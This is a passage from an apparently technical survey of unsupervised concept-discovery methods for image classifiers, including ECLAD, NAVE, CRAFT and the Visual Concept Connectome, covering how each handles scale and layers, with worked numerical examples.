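Pad fills the hidden positions next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours, then works outwards until the border is *k* positions wide. This avoids an abrupt edge. For example, a hidden position next to the values 4, 6 and 8 gets a 6. MaxPool marks an output as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible. Without this rule, the visible region would shrink at every layer. When the network averages over positions at the end, it includes only the visible ones, so the empty space around a small region doesn't affect the average.

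Balasubramanian and Feizi removed 16-pixel squares covering up to half of each ImageNet picture, and a ResNet-50 with layer masking still classified over 70% of the pictures correctly. HU-MCD applies the technique from the second layer on. In tests by Grobrügge and colleagues, concept scores were more faithful with masking than with grey filling, whether or not they also enlarged the segments.

The regions come from SAM, the segmentation model that Explain Any Concept also uses. One part of the model encodes the picture, a second encodes a prompt such as a point or a box, and a third combines the two into an outline (*Segment Anything*, 2023).

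*ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a rival method based on sparse autoencoders, reports that HU-MCD typically finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes such as military aircraft. This seems to follow from cutting along outlines, because a dog's fur has no outline separate from the dog's. So although HU-MCD keeps patches at their original size, it may miss the textures that ACE's smallest segments are meant to capture.

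### Concepts with more than one direction

Most discovery methods represent a concept as a single direction in the network's activations. HU-MCD follows Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, who allow a concept to be a subspace with any number of dimensions:

$$C^l = \text{span}(c^l_1, \ldots, c^l_{d_l})$$

A line can represent only how much of a concept is present, while a plane can also represent how the concept varies. For example, tyres photographed from the side and at an angle might produce different vectors in the same plane.

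To find the subspaces, MCD first expresses each activation vector as a combination of as few other vectors as possible. A vector in a low-dimensional subspace can be built from a few others in that subspace, so the non-zero coefficients tend to link vectors that share a subspace. A second algorithm uses these links to group the vectors into clusters, and PCA finds the main directions of each cluster. An extra subspace collects whatever the concepts leave out.

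MCD takes one vector from every position in the activation map of a whole photograph, so it doesn't need to cut or resize anything. This makes its heatmaps blocky, and in HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues replace the positions with segmented regions. HU-MCD found from 11 clusters for airliners to 20 for police vans. It treats a cluster as a concept only if the cluster contains more than 50 regions.

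Suppose each activation vector has three numbers, concept A is the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and concept B is the line through (0, 1, 1). The vector (2, 3, 1) splits into (2, 2, 0) from A and (0, 1, 1) from B. The lengths of these parts, 2.8 and 1.4, measure how strongly each concept is present. If a class has weights (1, 0.5, −1), A adds 3 to its logit and B subtracts 0.5. The total, 2.5, is the full logit apart from a constant. As with single directions, this exact division usually works only in the last hidden layer.

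Vielhaben and colleagues needed about five subspaces per class to account for half of the classifier's weights, while PCA needed about 147 single directions. The list of concepts is shorter because each subspace has 44 dimensions on average, and the five together use more than 200 directions.

Broad concepts could help a method that keeps regions at their original size. ABC split traffic lights at two zoom levels into two concepts, but a single subspace might hold both. A subspace might equally hold both the harmless pinhole and the larger defective one, which the casting inspector needs to tell apart.

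### Covering ever smaller squares

Another way to keep the magnification is to leave the photograph intact and cover one part at a time. In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) do this in two stages. Maximum Activation Groups Extraction (MAGE) finds the concepts, and Multiscale Interpretable Visualization (Ms-IV) shows where they appear.

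MAGE treats a concept as a group of filters that respond in the same places. It divides each photograph into square patches and runs each patch through the convolutional layers, which accept inputs of any size. For every filter in the last layer, it records the position of the patch with the largest total activation. If a filter responds most at column 2, row 1 in the first photograph and column 3, row 3 in the second, its description is (2, 1, 3, 3). A filter described by (2, 1, 3, 2) probably belongs to the same concept, while one described by (4, 4, 1, 1) probably doesn't. The experiments used five patches from each of 512 cat and dog photographs, giving 5,120 numbers per filter. K-means then sorted the filters into 9 groups for VGG-16 and 11 for ResNet-18. Since MAGE compares only positions, it can put filters for eyes and muzzles into the same group if the two are usually close together.

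To display a concept, Ms-IV switches off all the filters outside the concept's group and ranks the photographs of a class by their score for that class. It then blacks out one quarter of the chosen photograph at a time and counts how many places the photograph moves in the ranking. If the four quarters cause shifts of 40, 4, 30 and 2 places, and the user sets the threshold at 75% of the largest shift, Ms-IV keeps the quarters with shifts of 40 and 30. It divides each of these into four and repeats the procedure until it reaches a minimum patch size. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the squares would be 112 pixels wide, then 56, then 28, and so on.

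Using ranks relates each photograph to the rest of its class, but also makes importance depend on how close together the scores are. If the top photograph scores 9.0 and the next three score 8.9, 8.8 and 8.7, a fall of 0.35 moves it three places. If the next photograph scores 7.0 instead, the same fall doesn't move it. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they want a change to count for less where the network's outputs are sparse.

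Ms-IV covers several scales in one run and preserves the surroundings of each square, which neither SPACE nor HU-MCD does. But it adds up the shifts from all the squares that contain a pixel, so the final picture doesn't show which size mattered most. The search can also go wrong at the start. If an animal's eyes lie in different quarters, for example, covering one eye may have little effect, and Ms-IV may discard both quarters. Its black squares also have the same abrupt borders that triggered false activations in the masking experiments.

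The evidence that MAGE's groups are coherent concepts is mixed. Twenty-four people looked at pictures of cats and dogs highlighted by Ms-IV and largely agreed on which body parts were highlighted, most often eyes and muzzles. The results were much weaker for networks trained to tell warblers from sparrows. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues matched the centre of each highlighted area to the nearest annotated bird part. For an average concept, the two most common parts together accounted for only about a fifth of the pictures, while about a quarter of the highlighted areas were centred on the background.

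## Descriptors stacked from several layers at each pixel

ECLAD ("Extracting Concepts with Local Aggregated Descriptors") passes each photograph through the network whole, unlike methods that enlarge, tile or mask the picture first. It gets the different scales from the network's layers, where early layers respond to small details and later ones to larger patterns.

In ECLAD, whether a large wheel and a small one count as the same concept depends on the network, whereas ACE and SPACE fix this in advance. If the network has learned to represent wheels of both sizes similarly, their descriptors will be similar and clustering should merge them. Posada-Moreno and colleagues count this among the method's main benefits.

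### Hypercolumns

The idea of combining layers in this way is older than automatic concept discovery. Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues (2014) used it in *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization* to outline objects and their parts precisely. The last layer of a CNN distinguishes categories well but is too coarse to locate things exactly. Early layers may locate a bar precisely, but they don't distinguish a horse's leg from a tree trunk.

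Hariharan and colleagues stacked the values that several layers compute for the same point in the image into one long vector, called a hypercolumn. One of their examples combines layers that compute 256, 384 and 4,096 numbers (channels) at each position, giving a vector of 4,736 numbers. Neighbouring layers are so strongly correlated that a small selection is enough. At labelling the parts of objects, classifiers that used hypercolumns scored on average 6.6 points higher than a strong baseline that used only the top layer.

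Those classifiers learned from labelled images. ECLAD builds the same kind of vector but has no labels, so it looks for clusters.

### From layers to concepts

Posada-Moreno and colleagues use four layers spread over the depth of the network. In VGG-16, these are the last four pooling layers, which shrink the activation map between groups of convolutions. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, their outputs have the following sizes. The receptive fields come from the formula for single-path networks.

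| Pooling layer | Channels | Positions | Pixels between positions | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 128 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 16 pixels |
| Third | 256 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 44 pixels |
| Fourth | 512 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 100 pixels |
| Fifth | 512 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 212 pixels |

ECLAD stretches each map to the size of the photograph with bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between positions with weighted averages of their values. If *U* stands for this stretching and *a<sub>l</sub>* for the map of layer *l*, the descriptor of pixel *p* is

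$$d(p) = \big[\,U(a_1)(p),\ U(a_2)(p),\ \ldots,\ U(a_L)(p)\,\big]$$

This vector is called a local aggregated descriptor (LAD). In VGG-16 it has 1,408 numbers. The first 128 describe a neighbourhood about 16 pixels wide, and the last 512 describe one about 212 pixels wide.

A photograph of this size has 50,176 pixels, and the experiments used up to 200 photographs per class, so two classes can produce about 20 million LADs, or 28 billion numbers. To avoid storing them all, ECLAD uses minibatch k-means. It computes the LADs of two photographs, assigns each one to the nearest of ten cluster centres, moves the centres towards their new members, then repeats with the next two photographs. All classes go into the same clustering, so the concept set describes the whole network, whereas ACE returns a separate set for each class.

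Each centre *γ<sub>j</sub>* represents one concept. A pixel belongs to the concept with the nearest centre, which gives a mask for every concept in every photograph:

$$m_j(p) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } j = \arg\min_q \lVert d(p)-\gamma_q\rVert\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

ECLAD shows a concept to people by darkening all the pixels outside the concept's mask. It can also locate the concept in a new photograph with a single pass through the network, whereas ACE would have to segment the photograph and process every segment.

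On the metal castings, the most important of ten concepts covered pinholes, scratches and deformed edges alike. The second most important covered well-formed inner edges, and the least important covered the background. An inspector could conclude that the network uses the right regions, but couldn't tell whether it distinguishes a pinhole from a scratch, let alone a harmless hole from a larger one. The network may not distinguish them, or ten clusters may be too few to reveal the difference.

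### Scoring the concepts

ECLAD's importance score starts with individual pixels. For each class *k*, ECLAD computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each of the four activation maps, then stretches and stacks the gradients just like the maps. This gives every pixel a gradient vector *g<sub>k</sub>*(*p*) as long as its LAD. The pixel's sensitivity is

$$s_k(p) = g_k(p)\cdot d(p)$$

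If a pixel has the LAD (2, 1, 0.5) and the gradient (0.3, −0.1, 0.4) for "defective", its sensitivity is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. This measure uses the size of the effect and ties it to the pixels where the concept appears, whereas a TCAV score only counts signs over whole images.

A concept may raise a class's score in every photograph, whatever the photograph shows. ECLAD treats this as a bias of the network and subtracts it. Let *S̄<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup>*(*E*) be the average sensitivity towards class *k* of all the pixels in a set of photographs *E* that belong to concept *j*. If *E<sub>k</sub>* contains the photographs of class *k*, the contrastive sensitivity is

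$$CS_j^k = \bar S_j^k(E_k) - \bar S_j^k(E\setminus E_k)$$

ECLAD takes the class *k<sub>j</sub>* for which this value is furthest from zero and divides by the largest absolute value found for any concept and class:

$$RI_j = \frac{CS_j^{k_j}}{\max_{q,k}|CS_q^k|}, \qquad k_j = \arg\max_k |CS_j^k|$$

The result, the relative importance, lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a network sorts castings into "defective" and "OK", and ECLAD has found three concepts with these average sensitivities:

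| Concept | Towards "defective", in defective / OK photographs | Contrast | Towards "OK", in OK / defective photographs | Contrast | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 / −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Smooth edge | −0.2 / −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Background | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The background raises the "defective" score equally in both kinds of photographs, so its importance is zero. Because the score averages over pixels, a hole doesn't rank lower for being small.

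However, the subtraction compares how strongly a concept acts per pixel and ignores how often the concept occurs. If hole pixels had a sensitivity of 0.8 towards "defective" in both kinds of photographs, the contrast for that class would be zero, even if holes were a hundred times as common in defective castings. If holes never occurred in the OK photographs, there would be nothing to subtract and the contrast would be 0.8. A few stray pixels could therefore change the score a lot. ECLAD's scores were still more accurate than ACE's in tests on synthetic images with known answers, so this problem may be rare.

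### A cheaper score for industry

ECLAD needs one pass per photograph to find the concepts and another for each class to score them. Posada-Moreno and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for networks with fewer than about 20 classes. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues, 2023) keeps the LADs and the clustering but replaces the score with one that needs a single pass per photograph. It states that the original score needs one evaluation for every combination of concept and class. That number seems too high, since the gradient for a class can be used to score every concept.

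The new score first reduces the network's output to one number. If *y* is the column of logits and **1** is a column of ones, that number is

$$G(y) = \lVert y\mathbf{1}^\top - \mathbf{1}y^\top\rVert_2$$

The matrix between the bars contains the difference between every pair of logits. For logits of 3 and 1, its entries are 0, 2, −2 and 0, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 2.8. For two equal logits, the result is zero. *G* is therefore large when the network separates the classes clearly. The method computes the gradient of *G* with respect to the photograph's pixels and adds up its absolute values inside the concept's mask:

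$$r_j(x) = \lVert \nabla_x G \odot m_j\rVert_1$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the gradient by the mask pixel by pixel. A concept's importance is the average of *r<sub>j</sub>* over the photographs that contain it, divided by the highest such average among all concepts.

This saves a lot of computation but also discards information. The score has no sign and isn't tied to a class, so it can't show whether a concept counts for or against "defective". It also sums over pixels instead of averaging, which favours concepts that cover a large area. If a defect in a photograph covers 900 pixels with a gradient of 0.01 each, and the background covers 800,000 pixels with a gradient of 0.0001 each, the defect scores 9 and the background scores 80, even though the gradient at each defect pixel is a hundred times as large.

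In practice, this didn't hide the small defects. For example, one network sorted images of carbon-fibre textiles into folds, gaps and normal material. Two concepts for folds ranked highest. A concept for gaps came next with a score of 0.14, and unrelated concepts scored below 0.03. Since gaps define one of the three classes, the gap concept's low score may be partly due to its small extent.

### Layers with unequal weight

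K-means groups LADs by distance, and layers with more channels contribute more terms to that distance. Suppose an early layer has two channels and a late one has eight. A pixel has the values (1, 0) in the early layer and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) in the late one. Centre A matches it exactly in the early layer but has (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) in the late one. Centre B matches it exactly in the late layer but has (0, 1) in the early one. The pixel differs from each centre in every channel of one layer, but its squared distance is 8 to A and only 2 to B. K-means therefore assigns it to B, and the early layer does not affect the result.

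The size of the values also matters. *ParseNet* (2015), a paper on image segmentation, reports that activations in some layers were about a hundred times smaller than in others. According to *Towards a Deep Learning Framework for Unconstrained Face Detection* (2016), deeper layers often have smaller values, so the shallower ones dominate when a network simply stacks them. This can outweigh the effect of the channels, because a hundredfold difference in values becomes a ten-thousandfold difference in squared distance. Training with labels can partly correct the imbalance, but k-means uses no labels. ECLAD stacks the maps without rescaling them, so the dominant layer may vary from network to network.

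Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations (NAVE) is meant to correct the imbalance. It developed from *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024), which replaced ordinary superpixels with segments taken from a classifier's activations. *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024, revised 2026) presents the full method.

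NAVE works with blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up a network. The user chooses the blocks and the number of clusters, *K*. NAVE stretches the chosen maps only to the size of the largest one, not to the size of the photograph, so it has far fewer vectors to cluster. At each position, it divides every block's vector by its length and then multiplies it by a factor that depends on the number of channels:

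$$u_b(p) = \frac{C_{\min}}{1+C_b}\cdot\frac{U(a_b)(p)}{\lVert U(a_b)(p)\rVert}$$

*C<sub>b</sub>* is the number of channels in block *b*, and *C*<sub>min</sub> is the number in the shallowest chosen block. NAVE stacks the results and clusters them with k-means, usually with centres fitted on many photographs of one class. It uses only the network's encoder, the part before the final classifier, and doesn't score how important its concepts are.

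In the example with two centres, dividing by length alone restores the balance. The late layer's ones become 0.5, and the squared distances to A and B are both 2. The extra factor, 2/3 for the early layer and 2/9 for the late one, then changes the squared distances to about 0.10 for A and 0.89 for B. The pixel is now assigned to A, and the late layer, rather than the early one, has too little influence on the assignment.

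The same happens in a ResNet-50, whose last three blocks have 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, giving factors of about 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the normalised vectors differ equally in all three blocks, the shallowest block accounts for 76% of the squared distance and the deepest for 5%. Boubekki and colleagues present the two steps as a way to balance the blocks, but normalising alone would balance them better.

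Their own tests give the extra factor little support. They trained a second classifier to recognise the object in each STL-10 photograph from the share of the photograph that each cluster covered. It reached 90.2% accuracy with normalisation alone, 88.2% with neither normalisation nor the extra factor, and 86.2% with both. When they used the clusters to locate objects in another dataset, the success rate was between 59% and 61% in every case. The weighting of the layers may therefore matter less than the arithmetic suggests, at least for these tasks.

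For vision transformers, Boubekki and colleagues recommend using only the last block. NAVE then does not combine layers, so any differences in scale must come from within a single set of patch tokens.

### How well the method preserves scale

ECLAD and NAVE are scale-preserving, and they also keep each pattern's surroundings. This helped the industrial variant of ECLAD find separate concepts for binding threads 11 and 22 millimetres apart in a network that sorted glass-fibre textiles. The thread itself is the same in both cases, so a method that cut out one thread and enlarged it would probably have missed the difference.

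The methods stretch the activation maps. In the last map of the VGG-16 example, neighbouring positions lie 32 pixels apart, and the values between them are interpolated rather than computed by the network. If a channel is 0 at one position and 8 at the next, the pixel halfway between them gets a 4, which could resemble a third concept that isn't there.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared three kinds of interpolation, including one that copies the nearest value. The borders of the concepts changed, but the concepts stayed much the same. This suggests that the new values that interpolation introduces rarely create false concepts, although the comparison covered only two networks and simple images.

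A concept's mask can also be larger than the pattern it represents, because the network spreads information about the pattern to neighbouring positions. In synthetic images of letters, ECLAD's concept for the letter B included a halo around the letter. The halo disappeared only when the method used more than four layers. In another test, a concept marked the empty space on the right side of a letter C, where an O would be closed.

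Boubekki and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained a ResNet-50 to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays in which every healthy image contained a small black box. The network learned to rely on the box, and NAVE's cluster for the box covered a far larger area than the box did. So the masks aren't a reliable measure of a concept's extent, even though neither method changes the image's magnification. They show where the network's activations resemble the concept, which may include pixels that only lie near it.

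### One concept per pixel

A pixel on a car's tyre belongs to the tyre, the wheel and the car. ACE can return all three as concepts, because its fine and coarse segments overlap. ECLAD and NAVE assign each pixel only to the nearest centre, so they can't mark the tyre as both "tyre" and "car". At best, the car appears as a concept with holes where its wheels are. This is a serious limitation for a method that draws on several scales, because the mask can show only the part or the whole even when the LAD contains evidence of both.

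ECLAD must also assign every pixel to a concept, whereas ACE and SPACE can leave out regions that resemble nothing else.

The number of clusters therefore strongly influences what people see. Posada-Moreno and colleagues varied it for a network that distinguished the letters A and B among other symbols. With five clusters, ECLAD merged three irrelevant symbols into one concept. With ten, it separated them. With fifty, it split the letter B into its centre and its surroundings, though both pieces still scored as highly important. Similarly, when NAVE used ten clusters on a portrait with flowers above and below the face, it put the upper and lower flowers into different concepts.

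Boubekki and colleagues present the choice of *K* as a way to control the level of detail. However, running k-means again with a larger *K* doesn't simply divide the existing clusters, so the new concepts may not fit inside the old ones. The output also doesn't link a wheel concept found with twenty clusters to a car concept found with five.

This limit comes from k-means, not from stacking the layers. NMF or an SAE could describe the same LAD as a mixture of "tyre" and "car". Hierarchical clustering would place each pixel in a series of nested clusters. Boubekki and colleagues suggest it for another reason, to remove the randomness of k-means, but note that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of pixels.

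## Concepts traced from late layers to early ones

ECLAD and NAVE combine layers before they search for concepts, so they must assign a tyre to either a wheel concept or a car concept. Other methods search each layer separately and then connect the results. The same tyre can appear in a wheel concept at one layer and a car concept at a later one, and people can examine a broad concept by looking at the simpler ones connected to it in earlier layers.

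Concepts from late layers may well need such an explanation. A classifier has to separate its classes by the final layer, and researchers commonly assume that the activations of a class's images merge gradually before then. Concepts that were distinct in an earlier layer may blend, so a method that examines only a late layer can return a confusing mixture. *CRAFT* ("Concept Recursive Activation Factorization") therefore starts at a late layer and goes back to an earlier one for concepts that people find hard to interpret.

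### Crops of equal size

CRAFT selects photographs by the network's prediction, not their labels, so its examples for "shovel" can include photographs that the network mistook for shovels. In one case, a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The concepts that most influenced this prediction were dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow. A method that used only correctly classified photographs could miss such errors.

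CRAFT then cuts crops from each photograph and enlarges them to the network's input size. The software documentation for *CRAFT* gives a default crop width of 64 pixels, so crops are enlarged 3.5 times for a network with a 224-pixel input. CRAFT is therefore not scale-preserving, but all crops in a run are the same size, so a hole three times as wide as another stays three times as wide, whereas ACE can enlarge both holes to the same width.

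The crops also need no grey filling. *CRAFT* justifies using them by pointing out that modern networks are often trained on crops. This argument is weaker for a network trained only on whole photographs from a fixed inspection camera.

In a CNN, CRAFT averages each crop's activation map over all positions to get one vector per crop. NMF then factorises these vectors into coefficients *Z* and a dictionary *D*. For "chain saw", the concepts included the engine, the blade, a person's head, jeans and a tree trunk. To describe a new photograph, CRAFT keeps *D* fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the photograph's activations.

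### Factorising a concept again

When concept *j* seems to mix several things, CRAFT keeps the crops whose coefficient for *j* is above the 90th percentile. It computes their activations in an earlier layer and applies NMF to those activations. The resulting concepts are sub-concepts of *j*.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate one recursion. Four crops show a tyre, a headlight, a tyre and a headlight above some road, and only road. A late layer describes each crop with three numbers, and NMF finds two concepts:

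$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\2&2&0\\2&2&1\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\\2&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second concept is road. The first has a coefficient of 2 for the tyre, the headlight and the crop with both, so its meaning is unclear. Four crops are too few to take the top tenth, so the illustration keeps these three. An earlier layer describes them differently:

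$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0&3\\0&2&2\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first crop now contains only the sub-concept "tyre", the second contains only "headlight", and the third contains both. The late layer had merged these two sub-concepts, which are separate in the earlier layer.

The recursion produces sub-concepts with narrower meanings than their parents, but it reuses the same crops, so the examples stay the same size. Getting smaller examples requires starting again with smaller crops. The user chooses which concepts to split and which earlier layer to use. In tests with people, sub-concepts were somewhat more coherent than their parents.

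A more basic problem is that NMF tries to reproduce the activations, whether or not the classifier uses them. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40%. Their own method adds a penalty to the NMF objective:

$$\min_{Z,D\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-ZD\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A)\,\Vert\,p(ZD)\big)$$

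Here *p* gives the predicted class probabilities, KL measures how far the second set of probabilities departs from the first, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. With this change, accuracy stayed at 100% for every class tested. The concept ranked as most important can also change. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur first. Recursion may not correct such an error, because it has no separate concept to split for a feature missing from the first set.

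### How much a concept matters, and where it is

CRAFT measures importance with total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each concept's coefficients by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and computes the class score *Y*. If *M<sub>i</sub>* is the multiplier for concept *i*, and *M*<sub>∼*i*</sub> stands for all the others, the index is

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad Y=h\big((Z\odot M)D\big)$$

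The numerator is the variance in the score when only concept *i* varies, averaged over many settings of the other concepts. Suppose *Y* = 3*M*<sub>1</sub> + *M*<sub>2</sub>. The two terms have variances of 9/12 and 1/12, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If instead *Y* = *M*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>, neither concept has any effect without the other, as would happen if a model recognized a guitar only when both its strings and body were present. Both indices are then about 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction.

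TCAV scores depend on gradients, which tend to be noisier in layers further from the output. Sobol indices don't use gradients, and they ranked concepts better than TCAV in deletion tests on more than 100,000 images. However, they measure variance, so they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score. For example, if the class score is *Y* = −3*M*<sub>1</sub> + *M*<sub>2</sub>, the first concept lowers it but still gets an index of 0.9.

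CRAFT also makes a heatmap for each concept, called a concept attribution map. Doing this with gradients requires working out how each pixel affects the concept's coefficient. Because the coefficient comes from an optimisation, CRAFT differentiates the conditions that the best solution must satisfy, rather than each of the optimiser's steps. With a fixed dictionary, a small change in the activations usually changes the positive coefficients as it would in ordinary least squares and leaves the others at zero. Standard heatmap techniques can then link these changes to the pixels. The map can show that a concept occupies only part of a crop, though a map made with Grad-CAM is only as fine as the layer's activation map.

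### The Visual Concept Connectome

CRAFT lists a concept's sub-concepts but doesn't measure how much each contributes to it. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) adds this measure. The method takes 50 photographs of a class and returns a graph with concepts at every chosen layer and weighted links between them.

VCC first segments the photographs from the top layer downwards. It groups positions in the last chosen activation map with maskSLIC, a version of SLIC that works inside a given region, and sets the number of segments automatically. It then scales each segment's outline up to fit the finer map of the next layer down and divides the area inside the outline using that layer's activations. Each segment therefore lies within one from the layer above. ACE's superpixels, by contrast, depend on colour and are the same for every layer.

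Next, VCC sets everything outside a segment to zero and, like ACE, resizes the segment to the input size. This removes the influence of the surroundings but changes the magnification. The network processes each segment, VCC averages the activations over all positions, and k-means sorts the segments at each layer into 25 clusters. VCC then discards clusters with fewer members than

$$-102+\frac{217}{1+e^{-0.0004t}}$$

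where *t* is presumably the number of segments in the layer. The minimum rises from about 7 members towards 115.

To link an earlier concept to a later one, VCC extends TCAV. Let *v* be the concept activation vector of the earlier concept, *q* the cluster centre of the later one, and *f* the part of the network between their layers. For each segment *x* in the later concept's set *X<sub>q</sub>*, with earlier activations *a*(*x*), the sensitivity and the link's weight are

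$$s(x)=-\nabla\lVert f(a(x))-q\rVert_2\cdot v,\qquad e=\frac{|\{x\in X_q:\ s(x)>0\}|}{|X_q|}$$

A positive *s* means that a small step towards the earlier concept brings the segment closer to the centre of the later one. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign that its explanation requires.) If *s* is positive for 30 of 40 "wheel on the road" segments when the earlier concept is "asphalt", the link has a weight of 0.75. As in TCAV, the weight depends only on the sign of *s*. VCC repeats the calculation with 20 sets of random images and removes links whose scores don't differ significantly from the random ones. The links from the last layer to the class are ordinary TCAV scores.

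A graph of four layers took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and a graph of all layers took 36 hours.

### Tests of the connectome

Kowal and colleagues first measured the segments at four layers, from early to late. The table gives their average size as a share of the photograph. The first two networks are CNNs and the other two are transformers.

| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | ACE, range over the same layers |
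|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.2% | 11.9% | 23.9% | 47.9% | 1.9–2.4% |
| VGG-16 | 3.5% | 6.8% | 15.5% | 46.8% | 2.2–2.8% |
| MViT | 7.5% | 15.2% | 28.1% | 50.1% | 1.0–2.5% |
| ViT-B | 10.0% | 24.4% | 35.8% | 54.1% | 1.3–2.4% |

The steady growth in segment size comes largely from the nesting, since a segment can't be larger than the one that contains it. This growth is therefore weak evidence that early layers represent only small patterns.

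The second test checked whether the network uses the concepts. For 50 ImageNet classes, Kowal and colleagues chose one concept at random in each of four layers and subtracted its direction from the activations. In every network they tested, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions.

They tested the links by averaging the weights along all paths from a concept to the class. Concepts with higher average weights tended to have higher class scores when the network saw their segments alone. But a concept's class score is summed over all its segments, so a concept with more segments can score higher even if each segment scores the same. Averaging the score per segment would have been a better test.

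The graph can help diagnose errors, as when a ResNet-50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw. Kowal and colleagues compared the photograph's segments with the concepts in the graphs for both classes. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, while the background and the folding hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers onwards. This suggests that the hood contributed to the error, although they didn't remove it to check.

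### Differences between architectures

In the four-layer graphs, late layers had fewer and more strongly linked concepts than early layers. ResNet-50 averaged 10.4, 8.0, 5.1 and 3.0 concepts per class from the earliest layer to the last. In the last layer, the networks typically had about two concepts per class, one for the object and one for the background.

The branching factor, the typical number of links per concept, fell steadily with depth in CNNs but stayed about the same in transformers until the last layer. Transformers also had more varied link weights in the final layer. Kowal and colleagues suggest that weighing concepts differently could help explain why transformers classify better, but their experiments don't test that explanation. For "tow truck", more than half of the late concepts in a ResNet-50 showed mainly background, compared with only one concept in MViT.

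Training also mattered. A ResNet-50 trained to match images with captions had an average link weight of 0.63 in the final layer, compared with 0.92 for the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels. Networks trained to depend less on texture or colour had fewer early concepts.

When all layers were included, the number of concepts for ten classes peaked at about 20, around 30–40% of the way through the network. Trends in link weights differed between networks. The weights declined in VGG-16's later layers, dropped sharply before the final layer of MobileNetV3, a compact CNN, and stayed steady in MViT. The user's choice of layers may therefore affect whether links appear to strengthen with depth.

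The method's settings may also affect the number of concepts. Every layer starts with 25 clusters, which is not far above the peak of 20. In ResNet-50's last layer, each segment covers about half of the photograph, so 50 photographs provide only about 100 segments, or four per cluster. If *t* is the number of segments, a cluster needs nine segments to be kept. The first layer provides about 1,200 segments, or 48 per cluster, and a cluster needs 32 to be kept. Pruning is thus much stricter in the last layer, which could explain some of the fall in the number of concepts even if the network's representations didn't become simpler. The differences between architectures are harder to explain this way, because their last-layer segments are similar in size.

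### Linking neurons instead of clusters

A VCC concept is a direction across many neurons, so the graph doesn't show which parts of the network produce it. Kwon and colleagues instead link individual neurons, counting each filter's output channel in a CNN as one neuron. Their Granular Concept Circuits explain one photograph at a time, although users can combine several.

The method starts with neurons that respond to the photograph more strongly than to 99% of other images. It traces each of these root neurons from early layers to late ones, the opposite direction to CRAFT. To find a neuron's links, it sets that neuron to zero and measures how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. It ignores any increases and divides each fall by the total to get a sensitivity score, so falls of 6, 3 and 1 give scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A statistical rule for extreme values then selects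 the unusually high scores.

A neuron can affect another one without representing anything similar. The method therefore also compares the images that activate the two neurons most strongly. If *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub> are the sets of these images for the first and second neuron, the overlap is |*T*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *T*<sub>2</sub>| / |*T*<sub>1</sub>|. The method links the neurons only if their overlap is at least as high as the layer's average. It then repeats the search from every newly linked neuron until it finds no more links.

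For a photograph of a scoreboard, this produced 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. A circuit for a peacock began with blue tones in general and ended with blue patterns on decorative objects. The later concept in this circuit was the narrower one, so later layers don't always hold the more general concepts. CRAFT, by contrast, looks for narrower concepts in earlier layers.

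In the main test, Kwon and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs, removed all the neurons in each photograph's circuits, and measured the change in the network's output. Across four CNNs, the average logit fell by 8.60. Removing the same number of neurons at random lowered it by 2.35, and removing neurons only from outside the circuits lowered it by 1.74. In three transformers, average accuracy fell from 73.6% to 39.7% without the circuits, and to 72.8% after random removal.

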